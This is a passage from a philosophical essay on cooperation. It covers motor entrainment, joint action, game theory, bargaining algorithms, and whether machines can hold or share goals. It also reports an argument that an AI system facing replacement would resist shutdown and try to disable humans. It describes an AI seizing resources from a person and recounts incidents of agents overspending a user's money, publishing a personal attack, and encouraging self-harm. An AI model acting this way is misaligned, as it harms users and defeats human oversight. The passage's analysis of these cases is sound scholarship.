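The disturbance shrinks only if 4*b* is greater than *a*, so anti-phase movement is stable only while *b*/*a* exceeds 1/4. In *Movement Coordination* (2009), Fuchs and Kelso explain that *b*/*a* falls as the movement gets faster. Past a critical speed, only the in-phase pattern is stable. When the fingers slow down, the anti-phase pattern becomes stable again, but fingers already moving in phase stay in phase because that pattern is still stable too.

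The model also implies that fingers about to switch should take longer and longer to recover from a nudge. It wasn't built to fit this effect, which experimenters can check. If *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, a disturbance to the anti-phase pattern shrinks at a rate of 1. If *b* drops to 0.3, the rate is only 0.2, so recovery takes five times as long. At *b* = 0.2, the disturbance grows.

For two people in rocking chairs, Marsh and colleagues add terms for random noise and for the difference between the rates at which the two would rock alone. The pair can lock at a phase where the pull between their rhythms cancels this difference, but if the difference is too large, no such phase exists and their rhythms drift apart. This would explain why walkers whose stepping rates differed by 12% almost never synchronised by accident. *Differing Dynamics of Intrapersonal and Interpersonal Coordination* (2015)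 adds that the pull is weaker between two people than between one person's limbs.

The equation describes how people adjust to each other, and none of its terms represents a goal. This does not by itself support the coordination view, because two people's movements could fit the equation perfectly without the people cooperating. The equation also describes a person moving a finger in time with a metronome, which is not cooperation, and *Movement Coordination or Movement Interference* (2012) found that people entrain to a moving image.

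### Emergent and planned coordination

Knoblich, Butterfill and Sebanz (2011), in *Psychological research on joint action*, distinguish emergent from planned coordination. In emergent coordination, such as entrainment, people's movements fit together because of links between what they perceive and how they move, whether or not they have a plan. In planned coordination, each person represents an outcome and their own part in bringing it about.

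Most things that people do together involve both intentions and emergent coordination. Butterfill imagines a couple who have just eloped toasting their escape with wine in plastic beakers. Their intentions can explain why they both raise a beaker. But something else has to explain how the beakers meet gently in mid-air, since nobody forms intentions about where a hand should be at each tenth of a second. A philosopher who thinks that cooperation needs a shared intention can agree with this and say that emergent coordination is just how people carry the intention out.

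The distinction between this kind of coordination and planned coordination is blurred in practice. *Key Elements for Human-Robot Joint Action* (Clodic, Pacherie and colleagues, 2017) cites several experiments in which people represented a partner's task almost automatically, even when they would have done better to ignore the partner. They formed the kind of representation that planned coordination uses, although they hadn't planned to coordinate.

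### Motor representations of a joint outcome

When you pass a mug from your left hand to your right, your left hand prepares to let go slightly before your right hand has a firm hold. Your motor system seems to represent the whole movement and derive each hand's part from it. Butterfill's *Lecture 09* (2025) considers the conjecture that something similar happens between people. When you pass the mug to me, each of our motor systems represents the mug moving from your hand to mine and works out something like a plan for both your movements and mine. If these plans match, and not by accident, your movements will suit mine.

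One conjecture is that two people's actions can have a collective goal because of how their motor systems represent the outcome. Neither person needs to think about the other's plans for this to work, whereas in Bratman's account each person's intention refers to the other's.

If you draw a straight line with one hand and a circle with the other, the line tends to bulge into an oval. In a 2017 experiment that Butterfill cites, della Gatta and colleagues had people draw lines while they watched someone else draw circles. They found evidence of this kind of interference when the two people had a joint task, but not when they worked in parallel.

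In another study, by Sacheli and colleagues in 2018, participants took turns with a virtual partner to play notes by touching a cube in one of two ways. When the notes formed a melody that they were playing together, a partner whose movements produced the opposite notes disrupted participants, but it didn't matter whether the partner made the same movement as the participant. Matching movements mattered only when there was no shared melody, and the notes then had no effect. This suggests that people who are making something together track what a partner's movement contributes to it more than the movement itself.

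The participants in these experiments knew which tasks were joint, so they may well have had a shared intention too. To separate motor representation from shared intention, experimenters would need people who represent a joint outcome motorically but don't intend to bring it about together. Butterfill calls the evidence quite limited, and says that even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't follow that some joint actions lack a shared intention.

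The conjecture is also a difficulty for anyone who hopes to explain cooperation without any shared goals. If people adjust to each other so precisely because each represents a single outcome for both, then this real-time adjustment depends on a collective goal.

### Wolves and dolphins

Coordination can also be studied in other animals, which are less likely to have elaborate shared intentions. In *Cooperation, Cognition, and the Elusive Role of Joint Agency*, Downes, Forber and Shepherd (2025) argue that joint action doesn't require complex cognition, beginning with the wolves of Yellowstone National Park.

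When wolves hunt elk, larger groups succeed more often, but only up to about four wolves. Beyond that, individual wolves contribute less, and the chance of a kill tends to fall. So each wolf may simply join in when doing so benefits it. Bison are more dangerous, and observers never saw a lone wolf kill one. The chance of success against bison rises until there are about eleven wolves, and groups of four or fewer are about half as likely to start chasing bison as they are elk. The wolves surround the herd and take turns harassing it until an animal bolts. They keep track of one another throughout, but there is no evidence that they signal to coordinate the hunt.

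Some dolphins are even more orderly. Off Hawaii, groups of 16 to 28 spinner dolphins herd fish into a dense patch and form a circle around it. Pairs from opposite sides then take turns darting in to feed. Off Florida, one bottlenose dolphin gives a distinctive whistle before driving fish towards a line of others.

Downes and colleagues also argue more generally that joint action shouldn't be defined as requiring advanced cognition. Many researchers think that early humans became clever partly because they had to hunt and forage together. If joint action required advanced cognition by definition, it couldn't help explain how that cognition arose. Some organisms also solve problems of cooperation with almost no cognition. Bacteria, for example, can sustain public goods, which benefit a whole group but burden the individuals that produce them.

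A definition loose enough to include bacteria may include too much. Downes and colleagues discuss an example from the economists Natalie Gold and Robert Sugden in which two animals want the same food. If one attacks and the other backs down, each is doing the best it can given what the other does. Many philosophical accounts seem to imply that the animals have a collective intention to divide the food this way, which is strange, since one of them gets nothing.

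Downes and colleagues suggest a scale for such cases that runs from "aggregative" group action, such as a flock of birds moving, to "interactive" group action. Signs of interactive action include paying attention to where partners are, responding flexibly to changing conditions, and communicating.

But the bison show some of these signs too. A bison that charges at a wolf tracks the wolf's position and responds flexibly, and the wolf responds in turn. Something else must explain why the wolves are hunting with one another and not with the bison. The obvious explanation is that all the wolves want a kill and their adjustments to one another make a kill more likely. They have matching goals, and their actions probably also have a collective goal. So the animal cases are good evidence against the claim that cooperation requires a shared intention of Bratman's kind, but not against weaker versions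 of the goal requirement.

### Interactions that change what people want

In a 2007 paper on what they call participatory sense-making, the philosopher Hanne De Jaegher and the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo start with the interaction, whereas most accounts of cooperation start with what each party wants and then ask whether their goals are related in the right way.

Two people meet in a narrow corridor and both step to the same side, then both step to the other, and perhaps back again. Each wants to get past, but their movements are so well coordinated that neither can. De Jaegher and Di Paolo use this example to show that an interaction can keep itself going without either person intending or controlling it. They call an interaction social only if both people remain autonomous while it lasts.

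"Sense-making" is their term for the way a living thing finds some parts of its surroundings significant. It becomes participatory when coordination between individuals changes what each of them finds significant. Suppose two musicians start to play with no tune in mind. Ten minutes later they are playing a slow blues, and both badly want to finish it well. Neither wanted that when they sat down, and perhaps neither would have come to want it alone.

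If this description is fair, the musicians' shared goal results from their cooperation, so it can't have been a condition for starting. A defender of the goal requirement will say that the musicians wanted to play together from the beginning, which seems true of most musicians but less obviously true of strangers who get talking on a train. Even if the strangers had no common goal at first, someone could say that they began to cooperate only once they had one. Participatory sense-making explains how goals can come to be shared, and it usefully corrects theories that treat them as fixed, but it doesn't settle when cooperation begins.

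### Keeping time with a robot

*Human unintentional and intentional interpersonal coordination in interaction with a humanoid robot* (2022) tested whether people also fall into rhythm with a machine. Participants moved an arm in front of a small humanoid robot that was moving its own arm. In some trials the robot kept to its own rhythm, and in others an equation adjusted its rhythm to the participant's. People coordinated with the robot whether or not they were trying to, and the coordination seemed stronger when the robot adjusted too.

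The first result is not very surprising, because people entrain to moving images. The second is more interesting, because it means a machine can improve coordination by adjusting to a person, even if it has no information about what the person is trying to do. But an equation that makes one arm follow another would work just as well if the person were trying to avoid the robot's rhythm.

### What entrainment lacks

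Entrainment by itself is at most weak coordination, like that of the boxers in a clinch. Clodic and colleagues think joint action also requires people to share a goal and understand how their actions together contribute to it. This requirement would exclude the boxers, but a less demanding one may be enough for joint action.

Two removal men carrying a large sheet of glass along a pavement may fall into step without meaning to, which keeps the glass from swaying. They may do the same when they walk home side by side after work. The entrainment is the same on both walks, but on the first it makes the glass more likely to arrive in one piece. That outcome is a collective goal of their actions in Butterfill's sense. On the way home, as in the rocking-chair experiments, the coordination has no such outcome.

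But a collective goal isn't enough for cooperation. Suppose the man in front trips. The man behind may walk on into the glass if he is only keeping time, but if he is cooperating, he stops at once, even though this breaks the rhythm. So a person who cooperates has to adjust according to what helps.

That is close to Hoc's requirement that agents try to manage interference to make the work easier. It doesn't require a shared intention, because the man behind might stop just as quickly for a stranger. But, as with the pilot and the controller, the help involves some matching of goals, since both men presumably want the glass to stay intact.

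An experiment could test for this directly by giving pairs a task in which moving in time with each other helps at first and then, without warning, starts to do harm. Some pairs would have the same goal, and others would have different goals but a reason to help each other. If the second group stopped moving in time as readily as the first, that would be much better evidence for the coordination view than findings that people rock in synchrony.

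## Cooperation between parties whose interests differ

A baker rents the ground floor of a building, and a trumpet teacher rents the flat above. The baker runs a loud mixer at four in the morning, when the teacher is asleep. He goes to bed in the afternoon, just as her pupils arrive. He could mix the dough by hand, which takes longer, and she could make the pupils use mutes, which they hate. Neither has a stake in the other's work.

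Two neighbours deciding whether to make noise are in a mixed-motive situation, in which their interests partly agree and partly conflict. Each would most like to make noise while the other keeps quiet, but both prefer a quiet building to a noisy one. In the game-theoretic sense, they cooperate if both hold back and each does better than if neither had, whether or not they want the same thing.

### How a threat can keep the building quiet

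The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard model of such a situation. In each cell of the table, the baker's payoff comes first and the teacher's second.

| | Teacher quiet | Teacher noisy |
|---|---|---|
| **Baker quiet** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Baker noisy** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If they face this choice only once, the baker does better by making a noise whatever the teacher does, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. The same is true for the teacher, so both make a noise and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each.

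Now suppose that they face the choice every day, with no last day in sight. Let γ be the discount factor, the fraction of its value that a payoff keeps if it comes a day later. Each neighbour follows a simple rule, which is to keep quiet until the other makes a noise and then to make a noise every day for ever. A baker who keeps quiet gets

3 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3/(1 − γ)

If he runs the mixer today, he gets 5 now and 1 on every later day:

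5 + γ + γ² + … = 5 + γ/(1 − γ)

Keeping quiet is at least as good as running the mixer if 3/(1 − γ) ≥ 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4γ, so γ must be at least 0.5. At 0.5, both choices are worth 6. At 0.9, keeping quiet is worth 30 and running the mixer only 14. If the baker cares little about tomorrow, with γ at 0.2, keeping quiet is worth 3.75 and running the mixer 5.25, so the baker runs the mixer.

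The threat is credible because, once both neighbours are making noise every day, neither gains by being the only one to stop. But making noise every day from the start is also stable, however patient they are. So the calculation shows that cooperation can last between people with different goals, but not that it will begin. Under this rule, one forgotten mute also ends the arrangement for good. And the rule only works if the injured party is still around to retaliate.

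The accounts of cooperation from earlier sections disagree about this case. The baker manages the interference in a way that makes life easier for both him and the teacher, so he seems to meet Hoc's definition. Levy would probably exclude him, because he helps the teacher only to help himself. Salomone-Sehr's agency condition needn't exclude him, since each neighbour threatens only to stop doing the other a favour.

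### Pure common interest as an edge case

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) treat cooperation as the problem of finding ways for agents to improve their joint welfare. They take the agents' preferences as given and say that cooperation is possible whenever those preferences aren't wholly opposed. They call pure common interest, where agents share a common payoff, "an edge case in the space of cooperation problems".

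In the simplest games, two players have two options each, which makes four outcomes. If neither player is indifferent between any two outcomes, each can rank them in 24 ways, so there are 24 × 24 = 576 pairs of rankings. Swapping the labels on a player's options doesn't change the game, and there are four ways to label both players' options, which leaves 576/4 = 144 different games. The players rank the outcomes identically in 24/4 = 6 of these games and in exactly opposite orders in another 6, and the remaining 132 are mixed-motive.

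Counting the possible games doesn't show how often people meet each one. An engineer who writes a robot's reward function may choose one of the six common-payoff games on purpose. Dafoe and colleagues accept that if a machine's preferences are exactly what its user intends, the two have a pure common interest. But the machine will also meet other people and their machines. In one example, a car needs to cross several lanes of heavy traffic, and another car will make room only if the first commits to moving on and not staying in its lane. Even if each car shared its own passenger's goals perfectly, the two cars would still have a conflict to settle.

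Dafoe and colleagues wrote at a time when machine-learning researchers were paying a lot of attention to pure conflict, where interests are wholly opposed, as in chess and Go. They roughly classified papers by keyword and found that about 10–15% of machine-learning papers' citations to multi-agent research went to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% for economics papers.

### An algorithm that bargains

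*Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) describes an early attempt to build a machine for mixed-motive situations. The researchers wanted an algorithm that could cooperate with a stranger within a few rounds, in games its designers hadn't prepared it for.

They needed a definition of cooperation that would fit any game, and chose the Nash bargaining solution. This is the outcome that maximises the product of the players' gains over what each could guarantee without any help, so the definition uses only each player's own payoffs. In the neighbours' game, either can guarantee 1 by making a noise. If both keep quiet, each gets 3 and the product is (3 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 4. If they take turns making a noise, each averages 2.5 and the product is only 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. So cooperation in this game means that both keep quiet.

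Crandall and colleagues compared 25 existing algorithms across the 144 games. Simple rules that reward and punish a partner's last move did well in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not across the whole set. The best performer was an algorithm called S++, which works as follows:

1. From the rules of the game, it computes a set of ready-made strategies, which it calls experts. Some of them punish a partner who departs from a proposed plan.
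2. It estimates the most that each expert could earn, and sets aside those that fall short of its aspiration level, the payoff per round that it currently aims for.
3. It picks one of the remaining experts and follows it for several rounds.
4. It moves its aspiration level towards what it actually earned. If it was aiming for 4 a round, earned 2 and gives the old level a weight of 0.8, it now aims for 3.6.

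S++ cooperated well with copies of itself but not with people. Across four games, a person and S++ reached the cooperative outcome in fewer than 30% of rounds, though people didn't cooperate consistently with each other either. Crandall and colleagues therefore added cheap talk, meaning messages that don't bind the players or directly affect their payoffs. The new version, S#, uses a fixed list of phrases to announce plans, make threats and complain. It also favors experts that fit its partner's latest proposal.

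They tested the approach in three studies with 220 participants, who played 472 repeated games. In the last study, 66 people played three games without knowing whether their partner was a person or S#. Cheap talk doubled the proportion of rounds in which both players cooperated, whether people were playing each other or S#. Two copies of S# playing each other cooperated even more often. People often broke their promises or abandoned a partner after a run of successful cooperation, and S# rarely did either. But S# sent more threats and hateful messages than people did, and less praise.

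In one of the games, players can cooperate even though their interests conflict in every round. Two players take turns picking from nine blocks until each has three, and some sets are worth much more than others. According to Crandall, Oudah and colleagues' 2017 preprint of *Cooperating with Machines*, a fair split gives each player 18 points, while a lopsided one gives 40 to one player and 10 to the other. If the players alternate who gets the 40, each averages 25, so both do better than with the fair split even though each gets only 10 every other round.

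S# aims only at its own payoff. When S++ plays a copy of itself at Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to give way, it first tries to bully its partner and turns to fair strategies when that fails. It keeps exploiting weaker algorithms when they let it. These results are good evidence that two parties can reach cooperative outcomes without a common payoff. They are weaker evidence that cooperation doesn't require a shared intention, because cooperation with people became much more frequent only when the players could propose joint plans. A person who accepts a plan to take turns may well intend that the two of them take turns.

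### People playing against language models

Unlike S#, language models can write any message. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 1,152 Chinese students play ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma for money, either with one another or with agents built on GPT-4, which was an old model by then. Before each round, each player sent two messages to the other. In the main comparison, the students knew whether they were playing with a human or a machine.

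People usually cooperate less with machines than with other people. Wang and colleagues tested machine agents with three personas. "Cooperative" agents aimed for the highest joint score, "selfish" agents aimed for the highest score of their own, and "fair" agents balanced the two while slightly favouring themselves. People cooperated clearly less with both the selfish and the cooperative agents than with other people, but there was no significant difference for the fair agents.

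The cooperative agents kept their promises and almost always cooperated, so they were the easiest partners to exploit. The fair agents occasionally broke an agreement, mostly to avoid a risk or an unequal result. People who played the fair agents also expected the most cooperation from other participants. So people cooperated less with an agent that aimed for the best total for both players than with one that put itself slightly first, which means that aiming for the best joint result isn't enough to make a partner reciprocate.

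Permanent retaliation can't explain these results, because participants knew they had a new partner in every round. Wang and colleagues suggest that people are willing to cooperate with partners who cooperate conditionally, even when they gain nothing by it. That may be right, but the analysis of why people cooperated is correlational, and the sample was narrow, consisting mostly of university students in one country.

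A machine's interests in such a game also aren't obvious. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) found that more than 160 studies of cooperation with machines differed drastically in what happened to the machine's payoff and what participants were told about it. In their own experiment with 1,198 people, participants reciprocated much more when they knew that another person would receive the machine's payoff than when they knew nobody would. Some apparent cooperation with machines may therefore be cooperation with the people who receive the machines' payoffs.

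### Trade as a reason not to fight

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, apply the Prisoner's Dilemma to conflict between humans and future AI systems that can pursue long-term plans at least as well as people and whose goals partly differ from ours. By law, such a system would belong to a company. A company whose system shares 40% of its goals would want to replace it with one that shares 80%, and the system would have reason to resist, since it can't achieve its goals once switched off. They argue that each side's best strategy would then be to disable the other quickly and permanently, even though both would lose a lot in the fight.

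They reject two remedies that seem natural. Threatening to punish the system adds little, because it already expects to be shut down. Giving it a right not to be shut down makes it better off only by making people worse off, and people can't credibly promise to respect that right as AI systems grow more capable.

"AI Rights for Human Safety" proposes letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies can. The contracts would cover ordinary exchanges, such as computing power in return for a cure for a cancer. A contract in which each side promised not to destroy the other wouldn't work, because the side that was destroyed couldn't sue. Both sides gain a little from each ordinary exchange, and if the exchanges continue for long enough, peace becomes worth more to each side than victory. The two sides have to agree on the terms of each exchange, but they don't have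 to share a goal.

An obvious worry is that people will soon have nothing to sell. Salib and Goldstein answer partly with comparative advantage, the economic principle that trade can benefit both sides even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in a day an AI system can produce 100 designs or carry out 100 site inspections, while a person can produce one design or carry out ten inspections. The system gives up one design for each inspection it does, while the person gives up only a tenth of a design. If the system trades half a design for each inspection, the person can do ten inspections and receive five designs a day instead of making one. The system hands over five designs instead of giving up ten to do those inspections itself, so it gains five designs a day.

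This shows that both sides can gain from trade, but not that trade is better than theft. Suppose that the land and electricity that keep the person alive would let the system produce 20 more designs a day. If the system can seize them easily, it gives up five designs a day to gain 20. The threat of permanent retaliation would not deter it, because the person could no longer retaliate. Unequal power is therefore a more serious objection than unequal skill. The baker and the teacher can keep their arrangement going because neither can get rid of the other.

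Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that conflict could still break out in many ways even with these rights. They also see the rights as a foundation for legal duties on AI systems, since a system with property and contracts has something to lose. That seems a sensible reason to start early, while people still have some bargaining power, but it leaves open what would keep the peace after they have lost it.

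### Living together by convention

A second proposal relies on the rules that already let people with different values share a city. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, think that some disagreements about values will last indefinitely, even among rational people who discuss them at length. In their view, a society stays stable because of its conventions and institutions, such as traffic laws, property rights, courts and habits of compromise. Drivers who follow the same traffic laws, for example, can share the roads even though their destinations and values differ.

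On this approach, an AI system should behave appropriately for its setting, and communities should be able to adapt it to their own norms. A system that learned to communicate where people value bluntness may seem hostile where they value tact. Leibo and colleagues don't expect an AI system's goals ever to match human goals exactly. They ask how to keep the mismatch from causing violent instability, and they treat an AI system that seeks power as one case of the broader problem of concentrated power.

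The main difficulty is that a stable arrangement may not be a cooperative one. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that people may follow a rule because they accept it as legitimate, because the state forces them to, because powerful people benefit from it, or out of habit. Tenants who obey a landlord's unfair rules for fear of eviction live with him peacefully, but it would be odd to say they are cooperating with him, and someone who accepts Salomone-Sehr's agency condition would deny that they are.

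People follow conventions partly because others can punish them for breaking them. A machine that nobody could punish would need some other reason to comply. This can be described as a problem of concentrated power, which human institutions haven't solved even among people.

### Cooperation as putting a common goal first

Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen link cooperation to putting a common goal first. Drivers coordinate when they choose which side of the road to drive on, and they cooperate when they keep to that side even though they could get ahead by crossing over. The researchers apply this distinction to AI services, whose providers may be tempted to save money by giving users a cheaper model than the users expect.

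Their remedy is a contract that pays for results. Suppose a cheap model costs the provider 1 cent to run and gives a good answer half the time, while a strong model costs 4 cents and gives a good answer 80% of the time. With a flat fee, the provider earns more by using the cheap model. If the contract instead pays *b* cents for each good answer, the provider earns at least as much on average with the strong model when 0.8*b* − 4 ≥ 0.5*b* − 1, so *b* must be at least 10.

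Someone has to judge the answers, which also costs money. In an experiment that Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe, researchers calculated the best contract for getting a provider to use the strongest of three models. The contract paid 3 cents for any long answer without further checks, and 47 cents for a short one that passed an inspection. The user did 14% better than with the best simpler contract. The calculation assumes that the provider responds to money as economists expect, and it is an open question whether AI agents do.

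The provider in these examples still puts its own profit first, and the contract makes the strong model the profitable choice. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen define cooperation by a common goal, but the mechanism they recommend works for parties who don't have one. The common goal is a standard for judging the result, and the provider can meet that standard without caring about it.

### Three types of cooperation between states

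Scholars of international relations face the same ambiguity, because states often restrain themselves towards rivals whose goals they oppose. It helps to separate three types of cooperation between states.

| Type | How it comes about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Each state adjusts its policy in the light of what the other is likely to do, without negotiating | During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both held back from deploying anti-satellite weapons |
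| Thin | The states negotiate, but each pursues its own goals | The two powers signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972 |
| Thick | The states pursue a shared goal together | Britain and the United States planned the war against Nazi Germany through a combined command |

Even minimal cooperation requires some regard for the other side. Suppose that two countries tighten their pollution laws at the same time, each only to modernise its own industry. Each gets cleaner air from the other's decision, but only by accident, so they aren't cooperating. To cooperate, each must at least intend not to obstruct the other's goals, even if its reasons are selfish. Similarly, if the baker had bought a silent mixer only to save electricity, he wouldn't have been cooperating with the teacher.

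Of the three types in this classification, only thick cooperation requires a shared goal. Some scholars reserve the word "cooperation" for explicit agreements, so they would exclude the superpowers' unspoken restraint in space, which falls at the classification's lower end. But their definition gives little support to the claim that cooperation requires a shared goal, because rivals can negotiate a treaty for completely different reasons.

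### Whether a mutually preferred outcome is a shared goal

Someone who thinks cooperation requires a shared goal can reply that the baker and the teacher do have one, since both prefer a quiet building and act to keep it quiet.

People can prefer an outcome without having it as a goal. Most people prefer a mild winter to a harsh one but do nothing to bring it about. The neighbours do act, so the reply has more force than this comparison suggests, but a quiet building isn't quite the goal of either of them. The baker wants to sleep in the afternoon, and he keeps his mixer off so that the pupils will use mutes. If he learned that they would use mutes whatever he did, he would switch it back on the next morning.

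In fact, each neighbour wants the arrangement to continue, so under that description their goals match. They probably also have a collective goal. Each responds to the other in ways that normally make a quiet building more likely, which satisfies Butterfill's condition. They don't have a common payoff, and unless they have discussed the arrangement, they needn't have a shared intention either.

Two people don't necessarily share a goal just because they both prefer one outcome to another. Any two players agree on at least one such preference unless they rank all the outcomes in exactly opposite orders. If that were enough, the players would share a goal in 138 of the 144 games, including games in which they go on to ruin each other. Requiring a shared goal would then exclude only cases of pure conflict, in which game theorists already agree that nobody can cooperate. Anyone who wants the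 requirement to exclude more needs a stricter definition of "shared goal", and then has to explain why the baker and the teacher either meet it or aren't cooperating.

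## Whether a machine can hold a goal and share it

A timer could keep the baker's mixer off in the early morning as reliably as the baker does, but it would be strange to say that the timer wants anything. People who disagree about whether machines can cooperate often disagree first about whether machines can have goals, partly because "the machine's goal" has at least three meanings.

### What "the machine's goal" can mean

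A machine's "goal" may mean the purpose that somebody gave it. Strasser and Wilby (2023), in *The AI-Stance*, quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who observes that an AI system's objective normally comes from outside the system. The manufacturer builds the objective in or the user enters it.

A machine's goal may also be a state inside it that steers its behaviour. Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, borrows a test for such states from List and Pettit. A system behaves intentionally if it has states that represent how things are, states that specify how things should be, and the capacity to act when the two don't match. Köhler thinks the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero probably passes. It represents the board, something in it specifies a win, and it makes moves that tend to lead from the current position to a win. The test is functionalist, meaning that it classifies states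 by their causal role rather than by what they are made of.

Finally, an observer may ascribe a goal to a machine because this helps predict its behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance. You can often guess a chess computer's next move by assuming that it wants to win, even if you know nothing about its program. Dennett contrasts this with the design stance, in which you predict that a thing will work as designed, and the physical stance, in which you predict its behaviour from its physical make-up.

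The table applies the three meanings to a thermostat, a lane-keeping system and a language-model agent. A language-model agent is a program that plans the steps needed to fulfil a user's request and carries them out with tools such as a web browser or an email account.

| | Purpose somebody gave it | State that steers it | Goal an observer ascribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | A comfortable room | The temperature setting, which it compares with a reading | "It wants the room at 20°C", which predicts no more than a description of the switch would |
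| Lane-keeper | A safe journey | The path it has worked out, which it compares with the car's position | "It wants to stay in the middle", which helps a driver expect the next tug |
| Language-model agent | Whatever the user asked for, within the developer's limits | Perhaps some pattern in the network, together with the stored text of the request | "It wants to book my flight", which is often the only practical way to predict its next step |

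A machine's purpose can differ from the goal its internal state steers it towards. Suppose that roadworks shift the lanes but leave the old markings visible. The lane-keeping system still has the purpose of keeping the car safe, but its internal state now steers the car towards a row of cones. Whether it shares the driver's goal depends on whether "goal" means the system's purpose or the internal state that guides its steering.

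It is also very easy to have a goal in the second sense. A thermostat seems to pass Köhler's test, and he stresses that the conditions aren't demanding. A language-model agent's behavior is easy to describe in terms of goals, but it is hard to find the state that steers it. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, thinks research on the inner workings of neural networks is too unsettled for courts to rely on. For now, people who deal with these agents mostly have to ascribe goals to them based on their behavior.

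Most ways of sharing a goal require little of a machine. It can serve a common purpose because someone gave it that purpose. Its actions and a person's can have a collective goal regardless of what is happening inside either the machine or the person. Its goal can match a person's if a state that guides its behavior has the same content, and a designer can aim for a common payoff by writing the person's ranking of outcomes into the software. Shared intention requires more, because an intention involves a commitment to the goal, which a machine doesn't have merely by being set to pursue it.

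### How steady an agent's goals are

Intentions have to be fairly stable and consistent with one another. If an agent dropped its goals whenever something distracted it, there would be little reason to say it had intentions.

Yao discusses several recent incidents relevant to this question. In March 2026, the *New York Times* reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent contacted people connected with the event and negotiated with a Swiss businessman. By morning it had agreed that Heyneman would pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. He couldn't pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

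This agent seems to have held its goal all night. But a human assistant would have known that Heyneman also wanted to keep his money, and would have woken him or waited.

In a case that is harder to interpret, a software maintainer reported in February 2026 that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its contribution. The agent's operator had reportedly told it to find bugs, propose fixes, respond to activity on the site and write a blog, and hadn't read the post before it appeared. The agent's actions fit two explanations. It may still have been trying to get its code accepted and resorted to bullying, or it may have acquired a new goal, to harm the maintainer.

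Yao looks in the agent's log for a chain of subgoals that connects the user's objective to the harmful step. Under this rule, the agent chose a means that nobody had authorised if there is a chain, and replaced the objective if there isn't. The rule is sensible for a court, although the reasons an agent writes down may not be what produced its behaviour.

Yao also bases a scenario on lawsuits against Character Technologies, a company that offers companion chatbots. Over many conversations, and without being told to, a chatbot starts to encourage a vulnerable user to harm themselves. Yao describes this as the chatbot's goals shifting. But the chatbot may never have had a goal that lasted longer than its next reply, and if so, its goals could not have shifted.

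These are reports and allegations that attracted attention because something went wrong, so they cannot be used to estimate how often agents lose track of what they are doing. To measure that, a researcher could give an agent the same task many times while varying the wording and adding obstacles and distractions. If the agent kept reaching the same result by different routes, that would be good evidence that it had a stable goal. If small changes in wording led to different results, it would be more accurate to say that the goal was in the observer's description rather than in the agent.

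### The argument against machine cooperation

The argument that machines can't cooperate is short:

1. Agents cooperate only if they share an intention, which each of them can do only if it has intentions.
2. Machines have no intentions.
3. So machines don't cooperate, with people or with one another.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise or say that a premise is true only to some degree.

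Köhler defends a similar conclusion without the second premise. He is replying to the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who thinks that a self-driving car acts together with the people who supervise it. Nyholm compares the car to a child who robs a bank with an adult. The child holds the gun and carries out most of the robbery, but the adult planned it and is responsible for it. Köhler grants that such a car is an agent with intentions of a simple kind and that its supervisors are responsible for what it does, but he denies that the car and its supervisors act together.

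Köhler considers the main theories of shared intention. Gilbert's theory requires people who act together to owe it to each other to do their parts, and Köhler thinks that only agents capable of moral responsibility can owe anything. Searle treats we-intentions as a biological phenomenon, which excludes machines. Bratman's theory is the most promising for Nyholm, because it builds shared intentions out of ordinary ones. But a car can do its job if it intends to drive to the station and its passenger intends to use it to get there. Neither has to intend that *they* drive there together. Putting the passenger in charge doesn't solve the problem, because Scott Shapiro's version of Bratman's theory, which covers people who give and take orders, still requires them to share an intention.

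This shows only that a car needn't share an intention with its passenger. Köhler leaves open whether a machine with the right design could share one with somebody. His argument also relies on the first premise. In 2020 he could describe it as common ground among theories of acting together, but Salomone-Sehr and Levy have since rejected it.

Köhler proposes that people use such machines as instruments, as they use horses to travel and dogs to find drugs. That seems right, but something used as an instrument can also cooperate. A shepherd uses a dog to move sheep, but the dog also responds to his whistles, and he changes his own position when he sees where the dog has gone. Most people would say that they work together.

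*Conceptualizing Agency* (Zhang and Varshney, 2025) offers a different reason to think that machines can't share intentions. It starts from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's idea that someone who acts intentionally knows what she is doing, and why, without observing herself. A man sketching a robot can say why he is moving his pencil. If an AI tool shades the robot's arm and someone asks him why the arm looks like that, he may only be able to say that the tool did it that way.

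People who work together often can't explain everything about their work. A sailor hauling a rope in a storm may not know the captain's plan, but he can rely on the captain, who does, and he can explain what he is doing by what the crew is doing. Zhang and Varshney think nobody can rely on an AI tool the way the sailor relies on the captain, because the tool doesn't grasp a common aim and isn't conscious of anyone else's part in it. In their example, a playwright who replaces an actor with a program that reads the lines aloud is now working alone, even if the reading is good.

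Zhang and Varshney take their conditions for acting together from Ben Laurence, and the program comes closer to meeting them than they suggest. Laurence requires that some member of the group know what the group is doing, though the others may leave the explanation to that member, and that everyone's contribution make sense given the common aim. The playwright knows that he is putting on a play, and the program's pauses make sense because the scene is sad. But the program doesn't understand the play. Zhang and Varshney say that even a perfect model of other people's minds wouldn't give it that understanding, because it would still lack consciousness. If so, nothing a machine did could count as evidence that it shared an intention, and the dispute about cooperation becomes one about consciousness.

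### Three ways out

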